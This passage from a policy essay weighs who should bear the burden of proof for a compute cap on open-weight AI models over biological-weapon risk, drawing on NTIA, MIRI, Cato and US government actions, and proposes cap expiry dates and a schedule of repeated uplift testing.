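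The US government still follows this advice in opposing restrictions, but has weakened the monitoring. Under President Trump, it cancelled earlier requirements for developers to share safety test results (AP, *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*). In June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets officials examine certain models in the 30 days before release, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which relies on American media. In August the White House showed companies a voluntary testing framework that exempts open models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Xinhua adds that the framework concentrates on closed-weight American models with the most advanced cyber capabilities, though officials might later review open-weight models that make a breakthrough.

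CAISI's assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 include no scores for biological knowledge, so they are of little help to anyone who has to prove that open-weight models pose a growing biological risk.

Some opponents of restrictions would keep the burden of proof on a cap's supporters for a different reason. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that the greater risk at present is the damage government restrictions would do to innovation and liberty. On that view, supporters would have to show both that future models are dangerous and that a cap would prevent more harm than it causes.

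MIRI puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue AI development. It compares development to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake immediately. MIRI has superintelligence in mind, and the comparison fits biological weapons less well. The driver knows there is a cliff, but the biological risk may already have nearly levelled off, in which case stopping development would achieve little.

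A serious weakness of waiting for proof, as NTIA itself acknowledges, is that researchers can study a model's risks only once it exists, so the evidence for restricting it may arrive after its release, when restrictions no longer work. NTIA proposes watching closed-weight models, because open-weight models tend to match them later. It calls the time in between the "policymaking runway". In 2024, some of those who commented for NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* estimated this gap at six months to a year and a half.

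GLM-5.2 lagged closed-weight models by about six months, while Hong and colleagues' trial took more than a year. If researchers began planning a trial on the day a new closed-weight model appeared, people could probably download an equivalent before the results came out. To give useful warning, a laboratory would need staff, participants and a procedure ready before the model was released.

NTIA's approach also depends on companies continuing to train stronger closed-weight models, since those models provide the warning. It therefore suits a rule on releasing weights better than a compute cap, which has to take effect before anyone trains the model. To justify a cap by the same method, a supporter would have to show that the uplift from the best closed-weight models already exceeds that from released models by more than the tolerance, and then argue that the trend will continue.

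Acting without proof has the opposite problem, because the same argument could justify ever stricter limits. If ignorance about the danger justifies today's limit, it could also justify one ten times lower, or restrictions on running existing models. MIRI does propose a specific limit, but it calls that limit a gamble and accepts that setting it too low would leave "a huge amount of value on the table". A cap could also prolong the ignorance used to justify it, because nobody could test the models it prevented. Researchers could still run trials with the closed-weight models that existed before the cap, but only if someone funded the trials.

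Governments can lift an unnecessary cap and recover some of what they lost, but they cannot recall a dangerous open-weight model once it is released. This supports putting the burden of proof on developers for a limited period, provided the agreement also funds uplift trials and makes the cap expire unless the results justify renewing it. The expiry date is needed so that supporters of the cap have to produce evidence, and the trials so that governments have new results to consider when they decide whether to renew it.

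### When to repeat the test

As algorithms improve, a fixed compute limit could soon allow much more capable models. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year, and says recent data suggest it is falling even faster. At the slower rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP two years from now would match one of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today, which is almost twice the compute used to train gpt-oss-120b. MIRI's draft would restrict research on algorithms to slow this progress. Parties to an agreement without such restrictions would have to review its limit at least once a year.

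The released models need testing more often. David Robinson, a former leader on OpenAI's safety team, said the time between generations of models is now "measured in weeks", according to AP. Benchmarks can be run that often, but even laboratory trials every six months, as GovAI recommends, would miss some models. The agreement could therefore require a benchmark test of every major open-weight release, a laboratory trial every six months, and an extra review whenever someone steals a stronger model's weights.

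Each review should re-estimate both chances in the draft clause using current defences. If better defences had halved both, a 0.4-point increase would have become 0.2 points, which is within the tolerance. The cap could then end even though the models were no safer. Because wrongly loosening a cap is worse than wrongly tightening it, governments should be slower to loosen than to tighten, perhaps by requiring two favourable reviews in a row before loosening.
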